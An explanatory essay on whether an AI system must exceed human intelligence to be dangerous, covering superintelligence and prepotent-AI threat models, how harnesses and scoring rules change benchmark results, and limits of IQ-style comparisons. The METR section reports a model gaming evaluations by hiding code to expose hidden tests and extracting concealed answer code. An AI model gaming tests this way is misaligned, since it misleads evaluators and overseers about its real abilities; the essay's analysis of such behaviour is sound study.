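# Must an AI system be smarter than humans to be dangerous?

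## What the claim says and what its words mean

People in AI safety, the field that studies how artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause damage and how to prevent it, disagree about whether a system must be smarter than humans to do grave harm. A common view is that serious danger begins roughly when machines match or overtake human intelligence, and that any problems before then are ordinary software faults and misuse. For instance, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* links the need for protective measures to the approach of systems that "match or surpass human intelligence".

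The opposing claim is that danger depends on what a system can do, and that a system can do a great deal without being cleverer than the people it faces. As an argument it runs:

1. Harm on a large scale requires enough ability to plan, attack and defend.
2. These abilities can come from speed, numbers, access or narrow skill as well as from superior general intelligence.
3. So a system need not be smarter than humans to be dangerous.

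Planning means choosing steps towards a goal, attacking means damaging or taking over what others hold, and defending means withstanding attempts to stop the system. How much of each is "enough" depends on the opponent, just as the skill a burglar needs depends on the lock.

The conclusion does not strictly follow yet, because premise 1 makes the three abilities necessary for large-scale harm, while the conclusion also requires them to be sufficient, at least for a system with an opportunity and a reason to use them. With that addition the argument is valid, and it depends mainly on premise 2, an empirical claim that needs cases to support it. Premise 1 is also a little too strong, since a virus can devastate a population without planning anything. This does not weaken the conclusion, because it makes danger possible with less ability, but it does mean that only some kinds of harm need planning.

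### Necessary, sufficient, or merely worse

The claim is that superior intelligence is not necessary for an AI system to be dangerous. People arguing about AI often confuse this with whether superior intelligence is sufficient for danger, or whether it makes the danger greater. The claim doesn't deny either of those. For example, drinking is not necessary for a driver to kill a pedestrian, and it is not sufficient, since most drunk drivers get home without killing anyone, but it still raises the risk.

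There is less agreement than commonly supposed on whether superintelligence is enough to make an AI system dangerous. The AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020), in their long survey of research directions, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call superintelligence "plausibly sufficient" for threatening human survival, but deny that a system needs full superintelligence to pose such a threat. The word "plausibly" matters because a brilliant program on a computer with no network connection and nobody to talk to would have few ways to cause harm.

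It is easier to accept that more intelligence would make an AI system more dangerous, partly because it could weaken deterrence. States restrain each other partly because each can hurt the other. The reply to critics in *AI Survival Stories* points out that deterrence requires the two sides to be at least roughly comparable in power, and that this condition starts to break down with superintelligent AI. People could still threaten a system of about human ability with the loss of something. Someone can therefore hold that a system below the human level is dangerous and that one far above it is much more dangerous.

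Ability is also separate from intent and access. A locksmith can open almost any front door in town, but whether he burgles a house depends on whether he wants to and whether he can reach the door unobserved. The claim is only about ability. It doesn't cover what goals an AI system has, what its users want from it, or whether anyone has connected it to a bank or a power grid. A forecast of actual harm would need to consider ability, intent and access together.

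In premise 2, "access" means the working conditions that raise what a system can do in general, such as a command line, a web browser or a lot of computing time. Access to a particular target, such as a stolen password for one hospital's records, is opportunity, which can change quickly without any change to the system.

### Intelligence, capability and power

Intelligence is the ability to reach goals or solve problems across many situations. For example, a newcomer to a foreign city uses it to find a flat, a job and the right bus within a few weeks. Researchers disagree about how to define and test it more exactly.

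Capability is narrower than intelligence. It means what a system can do on a specified kind of task, with specified tools, time and computing power. For example, a translator who can turn ten pages of a contract into good English in a day with a legal dictionary might manage only six without it, despite being just as intelligent.

Power is the ability to change the world as one wishes, and it depends on resources, access, allies and position as much as on intelligence. The owner of an apartment block can raise the rent of a hundred households, even though some of the tenants are surely smarter than he is.

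In passages that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery" concepts and divide intelligence into capability and power. They find this distinction reassuring, and expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations even in a world of advanced AI. But if capability and power are distinct, a very capable system need not be in charge, and a system of middling intelligence need not be harmless, because it might still acquire resources or a strong position, or its users might hand them over.

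Even experts have trouble agreeing on what "intelligence" means. When Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell debated on a podcast whether the quest for true AI is a great existential risk, they spent a significant part of the debate on the meaning of the term, according to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*. Mitchell held that a machine must grasp what people mean by an incomplete instruction to count as truly intelligent. On her usage, a machine that does damage by taking orders too literally is not truly intelligent, but it does the same damage. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* reports that Garfinkel, who examined the classic arguments for AI catastrophe in detail, thinks most of them rely on fuzzy, abstract concepts such as general intelligence.

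One remedy is to speak of capabilities, or competence, instead of intelligence when discussing catastrophic risk. People associate intelligence with being human, conscious or emotional, none of which a system needs to do harm. The word also has links to harmful ideologies. It makes it easy to keep raising the standard, by deciding after each new machine achievement that the task did not require "real" understanding. It brings mathematics to mind sooner than politics, although skill at manipulation may be more dangerous. It is also so abstract that it can become an ideal no actual system could meet, whereas one can specify and check a capability.

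The reply is that developers do not choose a system's skills one at a time, though a list of capabilities suggests that they do. A reader who sees deception on the list may ask why anyone would build a system that is good at deceiving. But a model that has learned to predict what people will believe has learned much of what it needs to deceive them, and some companies are openly trying to build systems that are good at everything. Terms such as "cognitive ability" or "general problem-solving ability" make it easier to see why these skills tend to arrive together, and why they differ from, say, the strength of a robot arm.

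The two sides disagree more about forecasting than about danger. "Capability" is the better word for stating what makes a system dangerous, because a speaker who uses it has to name the task. But anyone guessing which skills the next system will have has to take into account that skills tend to come in bundles. This tendency also matters for premise 2. If dangerous skills nearly always come with broad ability, then narrow but dangerous systems are possible but rare, and the interesting cases will be broad systems that fall short of humans in some respects and far exceed them in others.

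### Why "human-level" is a poor alarm line

Such uneven systems don't fit well with the idea of a "human level" that AI either has or has not reached. People's hopes and fears concern more specific thresholds: the points at which AI can greatly speed up AI research, form and pursue its own goals, transform the economy, or threaten to take control from humans. "Human-level" is a proxy for these thresholds, and arguably a worse one the closer AI gets to them.

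Machine skills improve at different rates. Software is already faster than people, cheaper on the tasks it can do, and able to recall a wider range of facts. By the time a system reaches human level on the last skill that a dangerous task requires, it will probably be far above human level on several of the others, and still below it on many skills the task doesn't require. A system may also achieve the same result in a different way than people do. Go programs that beat the best players had a weakness that intermediate players could exploit once they knew about it. The programs had beaten champions while lacking a skill that anyone would have thought necessary to do so.

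An AI system's lack of a human ability is therefore reassuring only where the harm in question depends on that ability and nothing can substitute for it. A system that loses track of its own plan after an hour may well be safer as a result, since many attacks take longer than that, but being poor at recognising faces or appreciating poetry does not make a system safer.

One defence of the term "human-level" is that people understand it at once, and a law or a newspaper cannot list a dozen thresholds each time. The argument against it is also weaker for some thresholds than for others. Breaking into computers plausibly requires far fewer skills than a researcher has, but fully automating research might require nearly all of them, because any task the machine cannot do would still have to wait for a person.

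### Speed, number and quality

Premise 2 lists speed and numbers as sources of ability. Their effects differ because of how the steps of a task depend on one another. Serial steps must be done in order because each needs the result of the one before. A painter, for example, sands a door, primes it, lets the primer dry and only then paints it. Parallel steps can be done at the same time because none needs another's result, as when a thousand polling stations count their ballots on the same evening.

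Performance can be measured by latency, which is how long one task takes to finish, or by throughput, which is how many tasks are finished per hour. Suppose a clerk needs an hour to settle an insurance claim, and clerks cannot usefully share a claim. Ten clerks settle ten claims an hour, but every customer still waits an hour. One clerk who works ten times as fast also settles ten claims an hour, but her first customer waits six minutes. In general, if a task takes time *t*, then *n* workers in parallel have a throughput of *n*/*t* and a latency of *t*. A single worker sped up by a factor of *n* has the same throughput and a latency of *t*/*n*.

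*Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), makes a similar comparison using the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten ordinary people searching at the same time would find it only a bit sooner than one would. How much sooner depends on how much their individual search times vary. If each of them would need exactly five minutes, ten people would find it no sooner than one.

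Both measures matter in a conflict. Numbers help with preparation and with trying many targets, and speed helps once the other side has begun to react. The notes give the example of a theft at a Target store. An employee who tries to stop the thief reacts no faster than any individual would, but the company had applied its greater intelligence months earlier, when it arranged for someone to be there.

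Bostrom draws similar distinctions in his account of superintelligence. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines the term as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. His later book, *Superintelligence*, separates three forms, which the reading-group notes compare to ways of being a better baker, who can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones.

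*Speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. A passage from the book, which *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces, describes a mind running at 10,000 times human speed whose friend drops a teacup. For that mind, the cup takes hours to reach the carpet, long enough to order a replacement and read a couple of scientific papers. A fall of one metre would actually take about an hour and a quarter at that speed, which is still long enough. Nothing in the scene requires better thinking than a human's. The thought experiment gives no evidence that anyone can build such a mind. The mind would also have to wait for the outside world, since chemical reactions and delivery vans would not speed up.

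*Collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects. According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, Bostrom requires that the whole vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A large company can design every part of a smartphone, which no single person could, yet it does not qualify. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* explains that companies exceed individuals only at work that divides into many human-sized pieces done in parallel. Even where work seems to divide, returns may shrink. One commenter on the reading-group notes claimed, from his own counts of important discoveries, which the thread does not include, that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed poor organisation, while another commenter answered that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries.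 Both explanations are only conjectures in the thread, but both men doubted that ten times as many people would produce ten times the results. This matters for arguments, like the writer Holden Karnofsky's, that human-level AI could be dangerous because of the sheer number of copies.

Most people who say "smarter than us" mean *quality superintelligence*. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes this as a mind at least as fast as a human's and qualitatively much more intelligent. It could do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans do work that other animals cannot.

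In Bostrom's vocabulary, enough speed or large enough numbers can make a system superintelligent. A system that is dangerous because it is fast would then be dangerous because it is superintelligent, and the dispute would be about words. The claim has content only if "smarter" refers to the quality of thought. Wilks (2019), a lecture critical of Bostrom, gives that usage some support, because Wilks found it hard to relate speed as such to any advance in a program's intelligence. He added that enough parallelism can always supply more raw speed, which is true of throughput but not of latency when the steps must run one after another.

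Bostrom argues that each form of superintelligence could in time produce the others. For example, a fast enough mind could design one of higher quality. A system that starts out no smarter than its opponents may later become smarter, but the claim concerns what it could do before any such change.

### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger call an AI system *prepotent* if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as significantly as everything humanity has done to the planet so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if humans could not stop or reverse the transformation even if all of them agreed that they should. Altering the character of the change does not count as stopping it. The definition does not mention intelligence. A "system" can be any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate, so a large number of unremarkable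 programs could be prepotent together.

Critch and Krueger name three capabilities that might be enough to make an AI system dangerous. The first, technological autonomy, means outperforming the combined efforts of the world's top scientists and engineers, and a sceptic could fairly call this superior intelligence under another name. Replication speed supports the claim better. A virus can destroy a large animal without being more intelligent than its host in any natural sense. It only needs to overwhelm or get around the immune system, which Critch and Krueger call a "domain-specific problem". Social acumen, the skill of manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources, falls somewhere between the two. As a precedent, they cite the role of one man's speeches and writings in bringing about the Holocaust, though he also acted through a party and then a state, which are forms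 of power more than skill.

A prepotent AI system need not be hostile or even harmful. Critch and Krueger use the term *misaligned prepotent AI* only for prepotent systems whose deployment would leave humanity unable to survive. But they expect an arbitrary prepotent system to be misaligned, because humans need temperature, air, water and food to stay within a narrow range, and most large changes to the planet would eventually push conditions outside it.

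Critch and Krueger show only that catastrophe is conceivable without superior general intelligence, and in 2020 they judged that the AI systems then in use posed no existential risk. Their definition of "prepotent" is also much stricter than the ordinary meaning of "dangerous". A system could shut down hospitals across a continent for a month and not be prepotent, because people would eventually stop it. Since prepotence is defined by a system's effects, the definition provides no way to measure it in advance. One route to disaster they list is that developers deploy a prepotent system because they fail to recognise it as one.

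## How one AI model gets several scores, and whether it can be compared with a person

Developers and outside evaluators test AI systems before release to find out whether they are dangerous, and most tests produce a single score. In 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each received several very different scores on the same test without any change to the model. The testers had changed what a model could remember from one move to the next, or how they counted tasks on which it had cheated. Claims that a machine is or is not smarter than a person rely on measurements like these.

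### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released in March 2026 to compare how people and AI models learn something new. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games in which a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, so the player has to work out both by trying things. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowing a lot about the world would help little.

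The fewer actions an AI model needs to finish a level, the higher its score. If a typical successful person finishes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a* actions, the model's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)², capped slightly above 100%. Where people need 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. A level the model doesn't finish scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the game's score and the last contributes a third.

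Most people would score less than 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. When it says that humans can solve all the games, it therefore means that at least two people in ten solved each one, although six or more solved many of them. The figure *h* comes from roughly the middle performer among the people who completed the level, which leaves out everyone who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate fits the scoring rule, which penalises slow finishers heavily and gives nothing for unfinished levels. A model that scores 60% could therefore be better than the average tester and still appear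 to fall far short of humans.

### What a model remembers between moves

A model plays these games through a harness, the software that controls what it sees, remembers and can use. GPT-5.6 Sol at first scored only 7.8% on the official leaderboard. OpenAI found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the remaining record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part of it.

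The researchers then switched on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises older material instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. Sol now solved all six levels of one game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

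GPT-6 Astra went through a similar comparison on the day of its launch, this time with the foundation itself running both tests, on games that it keeps private. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" harness preserves its hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each setting of how much the model reasons before it acts:

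| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory made more difference than extra reasoning did. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with its memory intact and its reasoning effort set to "none" than with maximum reasoning and only its own notes. The 99.9% run was also cheaper than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 against $26,000. A model that has to work out the rules again at every move uses a lot of computing to repeat earlier work. Oddly, in the standard harness Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. Chance may explain part of this, since ARC Prize bases each score on a single run.

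Mixing harnesses leads to bad comparisons. Many news reports, including one that The Next Web admits to publishing, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, but the first number comes from the Provider Adapter and the second from the standard harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large jump. Similarly, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* set Sol's 38.3% against 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but Sol was scored on the public games and Opus 5 on private ones. ARC Prize's paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while its later testing policy describes them as harder than the ones behind the official scores, so it is unclear which model this favours.

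The foundation had a good reason to begin with a bare harness. Researchers at Duke University built one with strategies for particular games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. The 97.1% mostly reflected the researchers' ingenuity. But letting a model keep its own reasoning adds no knowledge of the games. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, made roughly this distinction in his response to OpenAI, The Decoder reports. He rejected harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to all customers, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. He conceded that this makes it harder to compare companies on equal terms.

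The standard harness's score is better for comparing two models, because both are tested under the same conditions. To judge danger, it is better to use the higher score, since someone who wants to misuse a model will choose the software that makes it work best. Even a score from the maker's own settings may be too low. Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness by the chip company Nvidia, according to The Next Web. A low score in one harness is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

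A high score can also mislead. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average it needed about half as many. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" in OpenAI's launch announcement. But ARC Prize declined to call Astra an artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most situations outside the games.

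Developers may also have trained newer models on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a test of this using Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

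### Eleven hours, seventy-one hours or two hundred and seventy

Sol's other set of scores came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR fits a curve to the results, with success becoming less likely as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that the hours are human working hours. A model with an eleven-hour horizon might finish an eleven-hour task in twenty minutes or in two days.

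Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same harness. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests its program would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

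METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, and leaving them out gave 71 hours. To see why the choice matters so much, suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds on 3 of 10 tasks, and its horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds on 7 of 10, and its horizon is longer than 16 hours. If the evaluator leaves out the four tasks on which it cheated, it succeeds on 3 of 6, and its horizon is exactly 16 hours.

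METR has few very long tasks, so a handful of them can move the whole curve, which makes the estimates very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval is 5 to 40 hours for the 11.3-hour estimate and 13 to 11,400 hours for the 71-hour estimate. The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other test results, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research. OpenAI had to approve the published summary, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

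A software buyer should count the cheats as failures, since a program that passes its tests by reading the answers may not do its job. For judging danger, it would be better to count them separately. They show that Sol can find ways around barriers its testers set up, an ability that tests of attack skill measure more directly, but they are not evidence that it could carry out a seven-week project.

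### Why IQ does not transfer to machines

People who want a more familiar comparison sometimes give an AI model an IQ test. The test's designers try it on a large sample of people and convert the results so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. An IQ is therefore a position in a human population. A person who scores 130 is two standard deviations above the average and did better than about 98% of people, but the score does not mean that she is 30% more intelligent than average.

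A machine can answer the questions on an IQ test, but it doesn't belong to the human population that the scores are based on. There are also too few people to check what a very high score means by comparing those who have it with others. On the usual bell curve, an IQ of 200 would occur about once in 76 billion people, several times as many as are alive.

The larger problem is that an IQ test is useful for people only because their abilities are correlated. People with a large vocabulary also tend to be good at continuing number series and rotating shapes in their heads. These correlations are far from perfect, but they are strong enough that an hour of puzzles helps to predict how someone will do at school or at work.

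The correlations found in people need not hold in machines. Repeating a long list of digits tests a person's working memory, but a language model can usually copy the list from its input. The other questions may have been in its training data. A model can also be much better at some tasks than others. According to OpenAI, Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, when it was scoring 7.8% on puzzle games that people often finish in a few minutes. The harness accounted for much of that low score, but even with its memory restored, Sol stayed below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. A first-rate human mathematician who struggled with these games would be very surprising.

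### Two definitions without a human yardstick

Two better-known definitions avoid the trouble with IQ by starting from what any agent does, whether it is a person or a machine. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They express it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

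where π is the agent and the sum runs over all computable environments μ in which the agent can receive rewards. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments get more weight. For example, suppose an agent earns 0.8 in an environment with a three-bit program and 0.2 in one with a five-bit program. The first contributes 0.8/8 = 0.1 to its total and the second only 0.2/32, or about 0.006.

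In principle this puts a person, a chess program and a thousand cooperating copies of a language model on one scale, but nobody can calculate it, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The lengths also depend on the programming language. The weighting is a choice too, and an agent that does well in many simple environments may do badly in the complicated one its owner cares about.

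Speed does not affect the score in this formula, because the agent and the environment take turns and the environment waits for as long as the agent needs. Two systems that choose the same actions get the same score, even if one takes a millisecond and the other a year. A thousand copies that discuss a move count as one agent, and they raise the score only if the discussion leads to better moves. In a real bank robbery, however, events continue while the thief decides what to do next. Two systems with the same Legg-Hutter score could therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are, unless one restricts the comparison to environments with a running clock.

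In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued against measuring intelligence by performance, because a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a given task with enough training data or hand-written rules. He proposed instead measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks were from the old. On this view, a student who learns to drive in ten lessons shows more intelligence than one who needs a hundred, even if they end up driving equally well.

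ARC-AGI-3 is an attempt to apply this idea, with the number of actions as the measure of experience. Its designers mention time and computing power as other resources that an intelligent system should save, but they score only actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that internal computation is therefore not counted. A system could run a million simulations, or have a thousand copies of itself debate for a week, then press a key once and be scored as having taken one action.

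Copies that act separately are different, because they can succeed even if they learn inefficiently. Suppose ten thousand copies each try one combination of a lock and share the result. Within a minute, the group has opened a lock that would keep a person busy for days. It has used up to ten thousand attempts, which is very inefficient by Chollet's standard, but inefficient learning did not stop it from opening the lock. Low efficiency makes a system safer only where mistakes have serious consequences. If the lock sets off an alarm after the third wrong attempt, for example, the ten thousand copies are almost useless, and the system would have to learn from two attempts.

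### Many skills and one scale

Some people think looking for a common scale is a mistake. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argues in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has no single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He asks how one would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than us. Kelly thinks machines will likewise exceed people in some kinds of thinking and fall short in others. He also expects trade-offs, because a device that does everything seldom does each thing as well as a specialised one.

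Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, reply in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a page for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that there may be no good way to say which of two siblings is smarter if one is better at composing music and the other at writing novels. But they think it is silly to insist that the two are level if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand things. They add that their argument doesn't need an exact ranking of people, chatbots and fruit flies, only that machines will eventually surpass people at skills of immense practical importance.

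A small calculation shows what each side gets right. An overall score is an average of scores on separate tasks, using weights that somebody has to choose. The table uses three test results for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra from Journal du Net's French comparison of the two models, *Code, bureautique, recherche*.

| Task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 81.8 | 73.5 |
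| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 67.7 | 57.2 |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 58.7 | 64.6 |
| Average with equal weights | 69.4 | 65.1 |
| Average with 70% on research and 15% on each of the others | 63.5 | 64.8 |

With equal weights, Opus 5.5 beats Astra. Astra wins if research gets more than about 61% of the weight and the other two tasks split the rest equally. Neither result is wrong, and further testing of the models wouldn't settle which weights to use. But Astra beats GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper OpenAI model, on all eight measures for which Journal du Net gives both a score, so no choice of positive weights on those measures could put Luna ahead. A single scale is therefore needed only when each system wins on some measures, and its ranking then depends on an arbitrary choice of weights.

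Dropping a task gives it a weight of zero, which can also change the ranking. In GDPx, a test of long professional tasks by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Opus 5.5 came first with 12% and Astra third with 9.6%, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. SemiAnalysis thinks safety filters lowered both scores. When it left out cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, the fields where the filters were active, Astra came first. A filter can make a model score badly on a dangerous task it could do without the filter.

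No current model is better than people at everything, so Kelly is right that who is smarter in general depends on how much weight each skill gets. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that this matters less for judging danger, because the harmful task largely determines the weights. Breaking into a computer network, for example, depends heavily on skill at finding software flaws and not at all on skill at composing music. This is why their last point, about skills of practical importance, is stronger than their example of the siblings.

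Kelly's objection also weakens the case for fearing AI less than he supposes. If "smarter than humans" has no meaning, it cannot be a requirement for being dangerous. His list of possible minds includes one like a human mind but faster, and one made of millions of dumb minds working together. He accepts that such minds would be superior to ours in some way, though he doubts that "superhuman" is the right word. People might still be unable to stop them. How far intelligence turns into power is a separate question, which the history of humans and conquerors helps to answer.

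Researchers who track AI progress still want one number, and the Epoch Capabilities Index is a careful attempt to provide it. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks and assumes that each model has one underlying capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which expresses how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is then

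1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50% on it, and more capable models should score closer to 100%. Epoch looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known results. Researchers can then compare an old model with a new one even if the two have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks.

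The drawback is that a higher *C* raises the expected score on every benchmark, so the curve can't represent the different strengths of two models such as Opus 5.5 and Astra. It treats their differences as deviations from the expected result. That is reasonable as long as skills improve together, as they mostly have in language models that companies train in similar ways, but it would work badly for a chess program. The index also ranks models only against each other, much as IQ does with people, so it can't be used to compare models with humans unless someone gives humans the same benchmarks.

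Some conclusions assume more than that the index ranks models correctly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi discusses METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. He states the gain in points on the Epoch index. Describing speed as doubled in this way assumes that a point means the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as lower down. This is a bit like assuming that a pianist who goes from good to excellent has improved as much as one who goes from beginner to mediocre, because an examiner gave each of them ten more marks.

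### From test scores to results

Even a fair and precise score measures only performance on a test. Most AI tests use tasks that a computer can mark, and developers can train models on such tasks more easily than on work where success is vague or slow to appear. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve quickly at coding but remained weaker where they needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's report on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities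 are getting harder to measure.

In a similar case, researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished scientific papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. MINT Research reports that the agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had misjudged what was worth publishing and had been slow to abandon bad approaches. Two papers are a small sample, and the judges knew their own solutions, which may have made them stricter. Naam argues more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate how long a task AI can handle in real research, and cites figures from inside OpenAI and Google. But these figures concern typical messy work, and an attacker can often choose a task with a clear test of success, such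 as whether a stolen password opens an account.

A randomised trial gives more direct evidence on whether AI can help untrained people with dangerous biology. Language models had done well on written biology tests, which led to worries that they could guide a novice through laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together imitate the steps for producing a virus. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

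These percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so one more or one fewer success would have changed the comparison. A rough calculation from these numbers gives a 95% range for the effect of AI help from nine percentage points worse to six points better. A six-point gain would nearly double the success rate, but the trial would probably have missed it. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results for the separate tasks, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, much smaller than the written tests had suggested, although the data are also compatible with no benefit. The participants used models from mid-2025, more than a year older than Astra, and those models could explain the manual work but not do it for them.

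## Whether intelligence explains the power of humans and of conquerors

The best-known argument for fearing a machine smarter than people compares humans with other animals. Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* by observing that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans dominate them because humans have cleverer brains. The survival of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. He expects that the survival of people would depend in the same way on a machine far more intelligent than they are.

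The analogy depends on human power coming from the intelligence of individual humans. If it comes mostly from something else, such as the habit of sharing discoveries, a machine could be brilliant and still achieve little, like a gifted person alone in a forest. A machine could also gain power over people without being smarter than they are, by using shared knowledge or winning allies.

### Apes and small children on the same tests

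Researchers can check the assumption by giving young children and other apes the same problems. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann and colleagues (2007) tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged about two and a half on 16 tasks. Some tasks were physical, such as keeping track of a reward while an experimenter moved the cup that hid it, or choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as copying a demonstrated way of opening a tube, following a person's gaze or finding a hidden reward that someone pointed to.

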